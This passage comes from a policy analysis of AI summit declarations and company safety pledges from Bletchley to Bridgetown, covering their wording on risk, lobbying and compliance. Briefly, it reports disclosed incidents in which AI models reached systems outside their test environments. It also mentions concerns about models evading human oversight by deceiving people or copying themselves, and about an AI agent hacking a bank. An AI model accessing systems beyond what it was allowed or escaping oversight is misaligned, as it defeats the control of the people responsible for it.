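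None of this quite accounts for the repetition. An official who merely preferred voluntary measures could have stated once, at the end of the declaration, that the measures were voluntary. Attaching the label to one initiative after another looks more like the work of a negotiator who wanted to leave no doubt that each was voluntary. The declaration also includes "voluntary" in the titles of two sets of guiding principles, but the file names to which Singh and colleagues link do not include the word. File names often shorten titles, so this is only a hint that someone added the label during talks on the declaration.

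Several governments could have asked for the "voluntary" labels. The United States was openly hostile to binding international rules, and China and Russia also guard their sovereignty closely. The EU had a more bureaucratic motive, since it approved the declaration under an internal procedure for non-binding instruments and explicit labels would have reassured its lawyers. But the EU had also approved the Paris statement, which uses "voluntary" only once, so its procedure cannot be the whole explanation.

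### The EU's reported reservations

DGA Group also wrote that the EU had endorsed the declaration while "reportedly" withholding support for certain deliverables because it thought they duplicated existing UN mechanisms. The consultants were evidently relaying secondhand information. The EU made no such reservation in public. In its press release *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), the European Commission said the EU would endorse the declaration and mentioned no exceptions.

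The claim is still plausible, because the declaration and the deliverables were separate documents with different endorsers. Singh and colleagues report that 25 countries and international organisations endorsed the charter on access to AI, far fewer than endorsed the declaration. The EU could therefore sign one without the other and not record a reservation.

The titles of the EU's papers offer some support. In January the Commission proposed to discuss a declaration "and possible related documents". In February the Council's secretariat asked member states to approve only the declaration. The Commission may have decided against the other documents because they overlapped with UN work. But India may equally have finished them too late, or the Commission may have thought they did not need approval.

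The declaration's wording would also have suited a government with such doubts. Signatories promise to work "in complementarity with existing international and other initiatives", and they "take note of" most of the deliverables, which in UN usage implies neither approval nor disapproval. An EU negotiator could have asked for these phrases, but an American one might have wanted them just as much, for different reasons.

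Nobody has publicly identified the deliverables to which the EU objected. They may overlap with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a series of meetings with its own scientific panel. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) argued that the UN was uniquely placed to propose safety frameworks and criteria for benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models. The Trusted AI Commons collects benchmarks, and its guidance note advises governments on policy. The lists of endorsers for the note and the charter would help to check DGA Group's report. If the EU and all its members are missing from both lists, the report is much more likely to be accurate. If France or Germany signed, the EU's objection was either narrower than DGA Group suggested or not shared by its largest members.

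If the EU had a concern, it was about duplication, not safety as such. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president representing the EU, said in New Delhi that the safety and security of society could not be ignored, according to NDTV's *Safety, Security Of Society Can't Be Ignored* (2026). The EU still accepted a declaration that does not contain the word "safety".

### Why the United States signed

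The simplest explanation for the American signature is that the text contained nothing the Americans had reportedly disliked a year earlier. In second-hand accounts, their refusal to sign in Paris was attributed to the words "inclusive" and "sustainable", the language on multilateralism, and references to the UN and the environment. None of these is in the New Delhi Declaration, and neither is the word "governance". Governments acknowledged AI's growing demands on "energy, infrastructure, and natural resources", but responded by recommending efficient systems. Because all the suspected causes of the refusal were absent, the signature does not show which of them had mattered.

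Signing also committed the United States to very little, which helps explain how Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, could "totally reject" global governance of AI on 20 February while his government endorsed a global declaration. In the same remarks he warned against centralised control of the technology, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026), a report from the news agency AFP. The declaration sets up no body with authority over anyone, so Kratsios's position is consistent with the signature if "global governance" means such a body.

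The United States and India also issued a joint statement that Friday, agreeing on a global approach to AI that would be "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", AFP reported. The closest passage in the declaration is more balanced, with governments favouring policies that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The Trump administration already had a text in its preferred language before India published the wider declaration, so it had less need to insist on that language in a document that China and the EU also had to accept.

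On the same day, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure AI supply chains. Its other members then included Japan, South Korea, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. In November 2026 India and the United States reached a further agreement with other partners on critical minerals, chip design and energy networks, according to the Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026). The American administration evidently did not object to international agreements on AI when it could choose the partners and the subject was trade or security.

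These deals suggest another motive for the United States to sign. India was hosting its largest diplomatic event on AI and had just agreed to join an American alliance, so an American refusal to sign its declaration would have been awkward. Nobody has produced evidence that the two governments traded one signature for the other, but the goodwill between them could have been enough to persuade the United States to sign.

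If American diplomats asked for particular wording, they did so before 10 February, probably in private comments on the earlier draft. The replacement of "inclusion" is the best available sign that they asked, or that India acted as though they had. Any such influence would be government pressure, and no company is known to have asked for "inclusion" or "safety" to be removed from the New Delhi text.

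Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with what its government said the year before. Downing Street complained then that the Paris statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did too little on national security. The text Britain signed in New Delhi does not mention governance, and it refers to the security of AI systems but not to national security, so the same objections would apply to it at least as strongly. This makes it somewhat more likely that Britain declined to sign in Paris because the United States did, although British ministers may also have wanted to please India or may have changed their minds.

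### The wait for signatures

India had planned to release the declaration on Friday 20 February, when the summit ended, but released it a day later. On the Friday, its IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, spoke of a "huge consensus" but would not give details of the text. He said more than 70 participants had signed and he hoped to pass 80, adding, "We are just trying to maximize the number." By the time India published the declaration, 88 countries and international organisations had endorsed it.

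The drafts support the minister's explanation for the delay. Such delays often mean that governments are still arguing over the wording, but the text India released on Saturday was the one EU officials had received eleven days earlier. The extra time did not alter the substance, although some government may have asked for a change on the last day and failed to get it.

Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined in the following days, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). An Indian embassy's copy of the declaration lists 89 endorsers, including Bangladesh but not the other two. The foreign ministry's list now has 92, because Colombia has also signed. These are 90 states, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries.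 Some accounts give the total as 92 countries plus both organisations, which counts the organisations twice.

Vaishnaw's remark is good evidence that India cared about how long the list of signatories was. A host that wants many signatories has a reason to remove anything that might put one off, even before a company or foreign diplomat complains. But he spoke after the wording was final, so we can only infer that India had the same priority during drafting.

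### Two readings of the wide endorsement

Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute saw the long list of signatories, and above all the American signature, as a sign of an "AI-industry approved" agenda. According to another AFP report, Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026), she also called the declaration "another round of generic voluntary promises" and thought it did not meaningfully protect the public.

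The Indian government took the same list as proof of success. Its public broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (News On AIR, 2026) described a "broad-based global consensus" on using AI for economic growth and social good. Independent Indian analysts were pleased too. In *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026), the Takshashila Institution welcomed the focus on spreading AI and considered it a great sign that the US, China, the EU and Russia had all endorsed the text. Singh and colleagues concluded that a Global South country could set the terms of a major discussion about technology.

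Kak's word "approved" can mean that companies were content with the declaration or that they shaped it. They were almost certainly content, since governments asked nothing of them and encouraged people everywhere to use more of their products. The claim that they shaped it requires evidence of influence, which the list of signatories does not provide. That list also includes Iran, Cuba and Russia, which have little reason to help American AI companies. Their signatures fit better with a text so mild that no government had grounds to refuse it.

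The host's reading also has problems. If the signatories really agreed on helping poorer countries obtain AI, most of them would probably have supported the charter written for that purpose, but it had little more than a quarter as many supporters. They would probably also have provided money, but Ravindran said that the Trusted AI Commons had not received enough funding to develop anything and would begin by collecting what others had made. Nigeria, which had signed in Paris, and South Africa are missing from the list of endorsers. They may simply not have sent anyone with authority to sign, but they are two of Africa's largest economies, and a consensus on development is less convincing without them.

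The two readings also overlap. Companies that sell AI and governments that want clinics and schools to use it can both favour rapid adoption. Critics think the companies benefit more from this arrangement. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026), in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, describe a bargain in which countries of the Global South offer their resources, land and populations to help AI companies grow, and they regard Pax Silica as a particularly stark example. But a government can enter such a bargain willingly and believe that it serves development.

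The best evidence for choosing between these explanations would be the first draft that India sent to other governments, together with their comments. If that draft contained duties for developers, such as testing models or reporting accidents, and these disappeared after companies objected to them, Kak would have a strong case, especially if the objections reached India through the American delegation. If the first draft was already as mild as the last, the companies could have influenced the text only before India sent it out, and the next evidence to check would be the Indian IT ministry's correspondence with them in 2025.

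The same papers would help show whether India's description of a consensus is fair. If developing countries asked for money, computing power or a firm promise of access, and then settled for a charter that signatories merely "take note of", the declaration records a compromise that required nothing of richer governments. If developing countries asked for little more than they got, India's description would be fair, however little the text obliges anyone to do.

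## Commitments that companies sign themselves: Seoul, New Delhi and Washington

A company can only lobby over a summit declaration, but it can refuse to sign its own voluntary pledge. A company that asks for softer wording in the pledge is therefore negotiating rather than lobbying.

When a company signs a pledge itself, researchers can assume that it affected the wording, which they would first have to establish for a declaration. They need to find out how much the company gave up compared with what it would have done anyway.

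A company's veto covers only its own signature, and using it may bring bad publicity, an annoyed government or a stricter law. A signature shows that the company preferred signing to refusing, but not that it liked every clause.

An organiser who wants many signatures also has to satisfy the most reluctant company. Let aᵢ be the strictest text that company i would sign. If n companies all sign a text of strictness s, then:

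s ≤ min(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

If three hypothetical companies would accept pledges with a strictness of up to 3, 5 and 8, a text they all sign can be no stricter than 3, even though the third company would have accepted 8. A weak pledge is therefore poor evidence of what any particular signatory wanted.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. The Chinese government itself signed none of the Seoul texts.

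Each company promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the Paris summit, less than nine months away. In it, the company has to set thresholds at which a risk, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". It also has to check whether its models have crossed a threshold or are close to doing so, and explain how it will keep the risk below that level.

For example, a company might set its threshold at a model that gives an amateur substantial help in making a biological weapon. If tests showed that a new model was near that threshold, the company would add safeguards and test again. If no safeguards were good enough, it would have to keep its commitment, in the text the UK government published, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is a much firmer promise than anything governments asked of developers in the Bletchley Declaration.

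Each company chooses its own risk thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. The commitments use the phrase "as appropriate" four times, to qualify the duties to assess risks before and during training, consider outside evaluations, consult the home government on thresholds, and share confidential details with trusted outsiders. Companies may also withhold information from the public if disclosing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit. They have to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company could comply by stating that none do.

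Governments at Seoul aimed to develop shared risk thresholds, as the law firm Freshfields noted in *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*. The companies' separate pledge does not require their thresholds to match.

### Where the Seoul wording came from

There appears to be no public draft of the Seoul commitments and no insider account of the negotiations, so the best clues are in earlier texts.

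In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from American and other AI companies, including commitments to test models with simulated attacks, protect model weights and report models' limitations. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues) describes all eight. The Seoul text lists "current best practices" on the same eight subjects in the same order, so its drafters almost certainly worked from the White House document. Nine of the 16 companies that signed the Seoul text had already signed the White House document, so the list added little for them.

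Some companies already had policies with such thresholds. Anthropic had published one in September 2023, OpenAI in December, and Google DeepMind four days before the Seoul summit. These three gave up little by promising a framework and stood to gain if their competitors had to write one too. They therefore had a motive to propose the idea, but the British government had also been asking companies about "responsible capability scaling" since before the Bletchley summit.

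The origin of the "as appropriate" clauses is just as uncertain. A company lawyer may have insisted on them, or officials may have included them from the start so that companies from six countries would sign.

The 2023 commitments are a clearer example of wording that changed between rounds of signatures. When seven companies signed in July 2023, the commitments covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. A company that never caught up with the leaders could have signed without having to do anything. By September, when eight more companies joined, the White House had changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, so the pledge also covered a weaker developer's next big model. A company's veto therefore does not always lead to looser wording, although Wang and colleagues do not report who asked for the change or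 whether any company resisted it.

### Two promises in New Delhi

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments on 19 February 2026. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, along with the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to Telecomlive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*.

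Under the first commitment, companies are to produce "anonymised and aggregated insights" into how people use AI, to help governments make policy on jobs, skills and economic change, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*. Reports differ on how firm this commitment is. Nolan wrote that companies agreed to analyse and publish the data, whereas IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* described them as working to generate evidence. Nolan's version would be easier for outsiders to check, because they can see whether a company has published something.

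The second commitment is to strengthen testing of AI systems across languages, cultures and practical uses, especially in the Global South. For instance, a system that performs well in English may give worse medical advice in Tamil, and a developer that tests only in English will not notice.

Both commitments suited the companies. Anthropic had been publishing an index of how people use its models since February 2025, and OpenAI had published a large study of ChatGPT's users that September. Any company that wants customers in India also has a commercial reason to test its products in Indian languages. The Indian signatories, several of which specialise in those languages, might do well in such tests.

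The initiative gives companies flexibility in choosing tools and evaluation methods, according to Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments*. Companies are more likely to have wanted this provision than any other, since it lets each decide what counts as a good test. But Indian officials needed a text that would work for both Google and a small start-up, so they had a reason to offer flexibility even if no company asked for it.

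Time observed that the New Delhi commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' efforts to coordinate action on AI risks. All five large American signatories had accepted the Seoul thresholds, and they made no further commitments on them in New Delhi. This may have been convenient for the companies, but the Indian hosts had chosen development as the summit's theme and had little reason to raise the thresholds.

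Vaishnaw said the commitments reflected "a shared vision for inclusive and responsible AI". Governments had left "inclusive" out of the summit's declaration. The American companies were evidently willing to sign a pledge he described this way, which is slight evidence that they were not behind the word's removal.

### The White House accord

A company chief reportedly wrote the first draft of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a pledge that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is part of SpaceX.

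The accord is a national text and did not come from a summit, but it is the same kind of agreement as the Seoul commitments. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks.
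2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that staff fix what they find.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it includes no penalties. The companies were already taking, or had already promised, some of the steps, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

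The account of its origins comes from anonymous sources. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the idea to a conversation at a White House state dinner the week before. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), Zuckerberg sat next to Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, at the dinner. He then discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the executives' lunch with Trump, while Huang gathered support. Politico's reporters confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, two of whom said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text.

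This is stronger evidence of a company's role in drafting than exists for any summit declaration. Two news organisations reported the same sequence of events, although some of the same people may have spoken to both. Neither specified which sentences Huang or the officials changed, so it is unclear how much of Zuckerberg's draft survived.

The background to one clause is fairly clear. It commits companies to ensuring that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". In the preceding months, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. After those disclosures, the executives could hardly have left the subject out, whoever drafted the clause.

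They were also under political pressure. In a September poll, 73 per cent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent thought it would be good to slow AI development, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Congressional elections were five weeks away. Amodei had been calling for a slowdown, but none of the four layers limits the pace of development. He signed anyway, and said how to address the risks was "still under discussion". The lack of a limit is what one would expect if the text had to suit the least willing signatory, though Amodei may never have asked for one in this document.

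Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both had accepted the longer, more detailed Seoul commitments, so they probably did not object to safety pledges in general.

On 4 August, before the accord, the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies and produced a voluntary framework for frontier models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the government had not published the framework. The accord is public, so outsiders can compare it with what companies do next.

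### Who has to do what, and who checks

The accord had no timetable at first. In early December the administration's AI task force agreed on dates with the six companies, as The Jerusalem Post also reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the table includes the main ones.

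| | Seoul, May 2024 | New Delhi, February 2026 | Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signed | 16 companies at first, more later | Five large American companies and four Indian developers | Six American companies and the president |
| What they must do | Publish a safety framework with thresholds, and hold back models whose risks they cannot reduce | Share insights into how people use AI; test across languages and cultures | Set up internal controls, a checking team, an external audit and a board committee |
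| By when | The Paris summit in February 2025, for the framework | No date reported | Checking team and auditor by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Who checks | Nobody outside the company has to | No checker reported | An auditor that the company hires, and its own board |

The Seoul text contains the most demanding promise, since a company could have to abandon a model it has spent a great deal of money on. The accord has the best provision for checking, because an outside auditor has to examine the company's controls. But the company hires that auditor, and the audit has no completion date. The companies promised only to "aim" to hold the board committee's first review by the end of January.

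### Whether companies kept their promises

Doubts about compliance arose early. Four developers had agreed around the time of the Bletchley summit to let the British government test their models before release. Computer Weekly, citing Politico, reported that by late April 2024 three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access.

Wang and colleagues carried out the most systematic study of the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an outside group test its models. They then looked for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met each indicator, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024.

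The average score was 54 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. The top six companies were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and companies that had signed earlier tended to score higher. Apple signed only in July 2024, so it had five months to act, compared with 17 for the first group.

The weakest results were on the security of model weights. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. The average score was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia. The five that scored higher were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

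These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. A company might protect its weights well and say little about it, partly because describing its defences could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could score zero on another without having broken it. Some signatories develop few models of their own, so they have few weights to guard. Still, the low scores show that the public could not confirm that companies had kept their promises.

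High scores don't show whether a pledge changed what a company did. OpenAI may have tested its models because it promised to, or it might have done so anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report what they did for each commitment, partly to clarify whether the pledge changed their behaviour. A government's influence on companies is hard to measure for the same reason as lobbying's influence on a declaration, because no one can observe what would have happened without it.

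There is less evidence on the Seoul commitments. The UK government had added more signatories by 7 February 2025, bringing the total to 20. Later that year, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks. Mistral AI and Zhipu.ai were among the signatories that had not published one, several months after the deadline. The deadline was still useful because it let outsiders establish which companies had missed it.

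It is harder to judge whether a company has kept to its framework. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing detailed safety information. Google said it had honoured its commitments. The Seoul text requires public transparency but sets no deadline for it, so both sides could defend their reading.

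### Whether pledges replace law or lead to it

Critics of voluntary pledges think companies offer them to avoid regulation. Yew and Judge, for instance, argue that voluntary testing can make binding rules look unnecessary. The White House accord is a recent example. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* called it a stopgap for federal legislation, which Trump opposes and Congress is deadlocked on. On the day of the signing, Trump said companies "have to self-police". Johnson said an earlier House task force's legislative proposals had been "rendered obsolete", partly by advances in the technology.

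Johnson's role suggests that the accord may have been meant to head off legislation. He has a great deal of control over which bills the House votes on, and the idea for the accord reportedly came from his conversation with Zuckerberg. If Zuckerberg offered the accord to prevent a bill, he was lobbying over the law as well as negotiating over the pledge. But Trump and many in Congress had opposed new rules before the accord existed, so there might have been no federal law even without it. Two representatives, one from each party, had circulated a draft AI bill in June. If its supporters dropped it and gave the accord as their reason, the critics would have much better evidence.

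Others see pledges as a first step towards law. The 2023 White House text stated that companies intended to follow it until regulations on the same issues came into force. The 2026 accord is vaguer: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

California has already made one such promise binding. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that breaks its framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. In the act, legislators noted that major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported enough. This is good evidence that voluntary practice led to the law, but weaker evidence that the Seoul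 commitments did, because the leading companies had started writing frameworks before that summit.

The Californian example also makes it harder to choose between the two views. Under the act, a company still writes its own framework and chooses its own thresholds, much as it did under the Seoul commitments. In 2024, legislators passed a more demanding bill, SB 1047, despite strong industry opposition, but Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic endorsed the 2025 act. A pledge can therefore lead to a law and also limit what the law demands, because a law is easier to enact if it requires what large companies already do.

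Companies may even ask for legislation once some laws exist. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a federal framework that would codify recent and pending state laws, according to *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026). A company that faces different rules in several states has a reason to prefer a single national law, particularly one it can help write.

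## Comparing the summits: why the texts changed

At Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to set risk thresholds. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also planned to identify their own, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. In Paris, governments did not mention thresholds. A year later, in New Delhi, they adopted a declaration that does not contain the word "risk". Nine months after that, in Bridgetown, the United Nations and Barbados devoted a summit to AI safety.

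Company lobbying could explain these changes, but so could the change of US administration in January 2025, the hosts' wish for investment, the growing number of signatories, or changed beliefs about how dangerous AI is. If one of these were the main cause, the texts should have changed when it did.

### Language on risk from Bletchley to Bridgetown

| Text | Language on risk | "Risk" | "Safety" | "Voluntary" |
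|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | The most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), May 2024 | Governments should address a "broad range of risks" | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, May 2024 | Ministers plan to identify thresholds for severe risk and propose them before Paris | 22 | 20 | 0 |
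| Paris statement, February 2025 | Governments will keep addressing risks to "information integrity"; no thresholds | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | AI should be "secure, trustworthy and robust" | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Bridgetown Call to Action, November 2026 | A call for action on AI safety and for investment in poorer countries' AI capacity | No count | No count | No count |

The figures come from a hand count of the body of each text, excluding titles, headings and lists of signatories. "Risks" and "risk-based" count as "risk", but "safe" does not count as "safety". The Bletchley and Seoul figures use the copies that the UK and Australian governments published, and Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) reproduces the Paris statement. News agencies summarised the Bridgetown Call without printing it in full.

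These word counts are crude. One of the 20 mentions of "safety" in the ministers' statement is in the phrase "social safety nets", and several others are in the names of institutes. The statement is also about 50% longer than the Bletchley Declaration, so its higher total for "risk" does not mean that ministers emphasized risk more. The drop in Paris is far too large to be explained by length.

The word "innovation" appears twice in the Bletchley Declaration, three times in the Seoul leaders' text, seven times in the Seoul ministers' text and three times in the Paris statement, but it did not replace "risk". The Bletchley and Seoul texts never use the word "voluntary", although nothing governments signed there was binding.

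The risks described in the texts also changed. At Bletchley, governments named cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation as areas of concern. The Seoul ministers were more specific, describing models that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, or that could evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. In New Delhi, governments wrote about security instead. Security usually means protecting a system from attackers, whereas safety also covers harm that a system does without being attacked. A government can therefore support secure AI without taking a position on models that escape control.

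### What became of the Seoul thresholds

The ministers promised less than their hosts announced. The UK government said in *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds" in the Seoul statement. In that statement, the ministers wrote that they "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit, which did not commit them to producing any.

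Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds beyond which they would not release a model, while countries would work together to define when risks become severe. Each company had its own task and a deadline, but the ministers did not name a country or institution to write the governments' proposals.

The summit's two host governments soon had other concerns. Rishi Sunak called a general election on the day the ministers adopted their statement, and lost it six weeks later. South Korea's parliament impeached President Yoon Suk Yeol in December 2024. Meanwhile, the French organisers had set up five working groups for the Paris summit. None was specifically on thresholds, though the group on trust could have taken up the subject.

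The governments that signed in Paris "noted" the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits, in effect leaving thresholds to the companies. A company may have asked the French to let the governments' own work lapse, but no public evidence shows this, and neglect is enough to explain what happened.

### The meetings of 2026

Governments returned to the subject of risk in the summer and autumn of 2026. In July the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. António Guterres told the opening session that even the people building AI could not keep up with its deployment, according to the UN's transcript, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. Johnson reported in *From AI to ‘killer robots’* that Guterres wanted any future agreement to put safety first, especially children's safety. Guterres later said that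 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in a discussion on AI before.

Industry had a place in Geneva too. Rebecca Finlay co-led the discussion on safe and secure AI and wrote about it afterwards in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). She heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit. Large technology companies founded it in 2016, and its members also include campaign groups and universities.

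Companies are even more prominent at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which also met that July. It is both a trade fair and a diplomatic event, so developers exhibit products and speak alongside officials. In 2025 the Chinese government used it to propose a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. The think tank Brookings saw that summer's meetings as evidence of a growing split between the two largest AI powers (*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026). Companies thus took part in meetings with quite different political aims, and their presence alone is a poor guide to what a meeting will produce.

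At the UN General Assembly in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, quoted by Global Issues. Guterres urged global competitors in AI to cooperate, warning that the world could not afford "a race to the bottom on AI safety" and that nobody could ignore the concerns of people working on the technology, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *UN chief urges global AI cooperation* (2026).

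On 21 September the leaders of Norway and Finland published a short appeal backed by 20 countries and the European Commission. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives the text and the first signatories. The leaders called for "mandatory pre-deployment testing", independent evaluation and shared reporting of serious safety incidents. They also wanted UN members to consider creating an international institution that could set standards and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed", which brought thresholds back into a government text 28 months after the Seoul summit.

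The appeal is about 250 words long and uses "risk" five times, slightly more often for its length than the Bletchley Declaration. A day later, 21 countries had signed it, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), and by 20 November 32 had. The first signatories did not include the United States, China, or the hosts of the four numbered summits (Britain, South Korea, France and India).

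France issued a text of its own on 9 November. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and large AI companies met in Paris and pledged to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents. Emmanuel Macron was almost certainly referring to this text when he spoke of the Paris Call for AI Security in Bridgetown two weeks later.

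### Bridgetown

Barbados has no frontier AI developer to promote or protect. It buys AI from abroad, and its prime minister, Mia Mottley, spoke in Bridgetown as a customer. When asked, she agreed that an AI company should have to pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank, and that her government should be able to cut off a company's models in an emergency. The power to switch a model off had to be "a condition of the sale", allAfrica reported.

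According to 谭, Mottley also argued that safety and inclusion were inseparable, because a country that cannot understand or regulate AI systems cannot protect its people. The governments that met in New Delhi had left both words out of their declaration. As a measure of the gap between countries, Gill said that high-income countries had 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries had six.

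In the Bridgetown Call to Action, the summit's organisers urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of the specialised chips that AI needs, Xinhua reported. Separately, Guterres asked UN members for a common framework for managing AI risks. He wanted it to include shared approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that could not otherwise implement them. Gill had said beforehand that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

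Xinhua reported that Guterres wanted member states to develop the framework within a year, but UN News quoted him as asking them only to "begin discussions". He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it.

Guterres said "we are issuing a call", which suggests that the UN and its Barbadian hosts were responsible for the wording. UN News and Xinhua did not name a drafter or any governments that had endorsed the call. The only participating company they named was Microsoft, whose president spoke by video.

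Norway and Finland have the best claim to have influenced the agenda. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reports that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded their appeal. She had an interest in saying so, but the order of events is consistent with her claim. The appeal came two months before the summit, Gill cited it in the meantime, and Mottley said participants had urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Still, Guterres had been calling for worldwide controls since at least July, so the appeal probably strengthened a plan he already had.

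The two largest AI powers kept a low profile. Before the summit, the UN expected the United States to send a senior diplomat and China to send experts. The two governments had also discussed AI directly in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). The White House had since obtained its own voluntary accord with six American companies.

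The Bridgetown meeting shows that an international gathering could call for safety again in 2026. It is weaker evidence of whether governments would agree to stronger wording, because the organisers had not planned a negotiated text and nobody had to find language that both the United States and China could accept.

### Did companies talk the risks down?

If company lobbying caused the changes, risk language should have weakened as companies gained access or lobbied harder. The declarations up to early 2026 fit this pattern. American AI developers spent much more on lobbying in 2025 than in 2023, and over the same period the word "risk" almost disappeared from the declarations.

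Corporate access alone cannot explain why the texts differ, because companies had access to all of these summits, including the two with the strongest language. They had 40 places at Bletchley, and at Seoul they made firmer promises about dangerous models than governments did.

Lobbying effort did vary, but that does not explain the later events. Safety language returned in 2026, and 11 AI leaders signed the Paris Call alongside heads of government, even though political groups backed by Meta and OpenAI were openly attacking people who warned of catastrophe. If companies' hostility to such warnings decided what governments wrote, safety language would be expected to fare badly that year.

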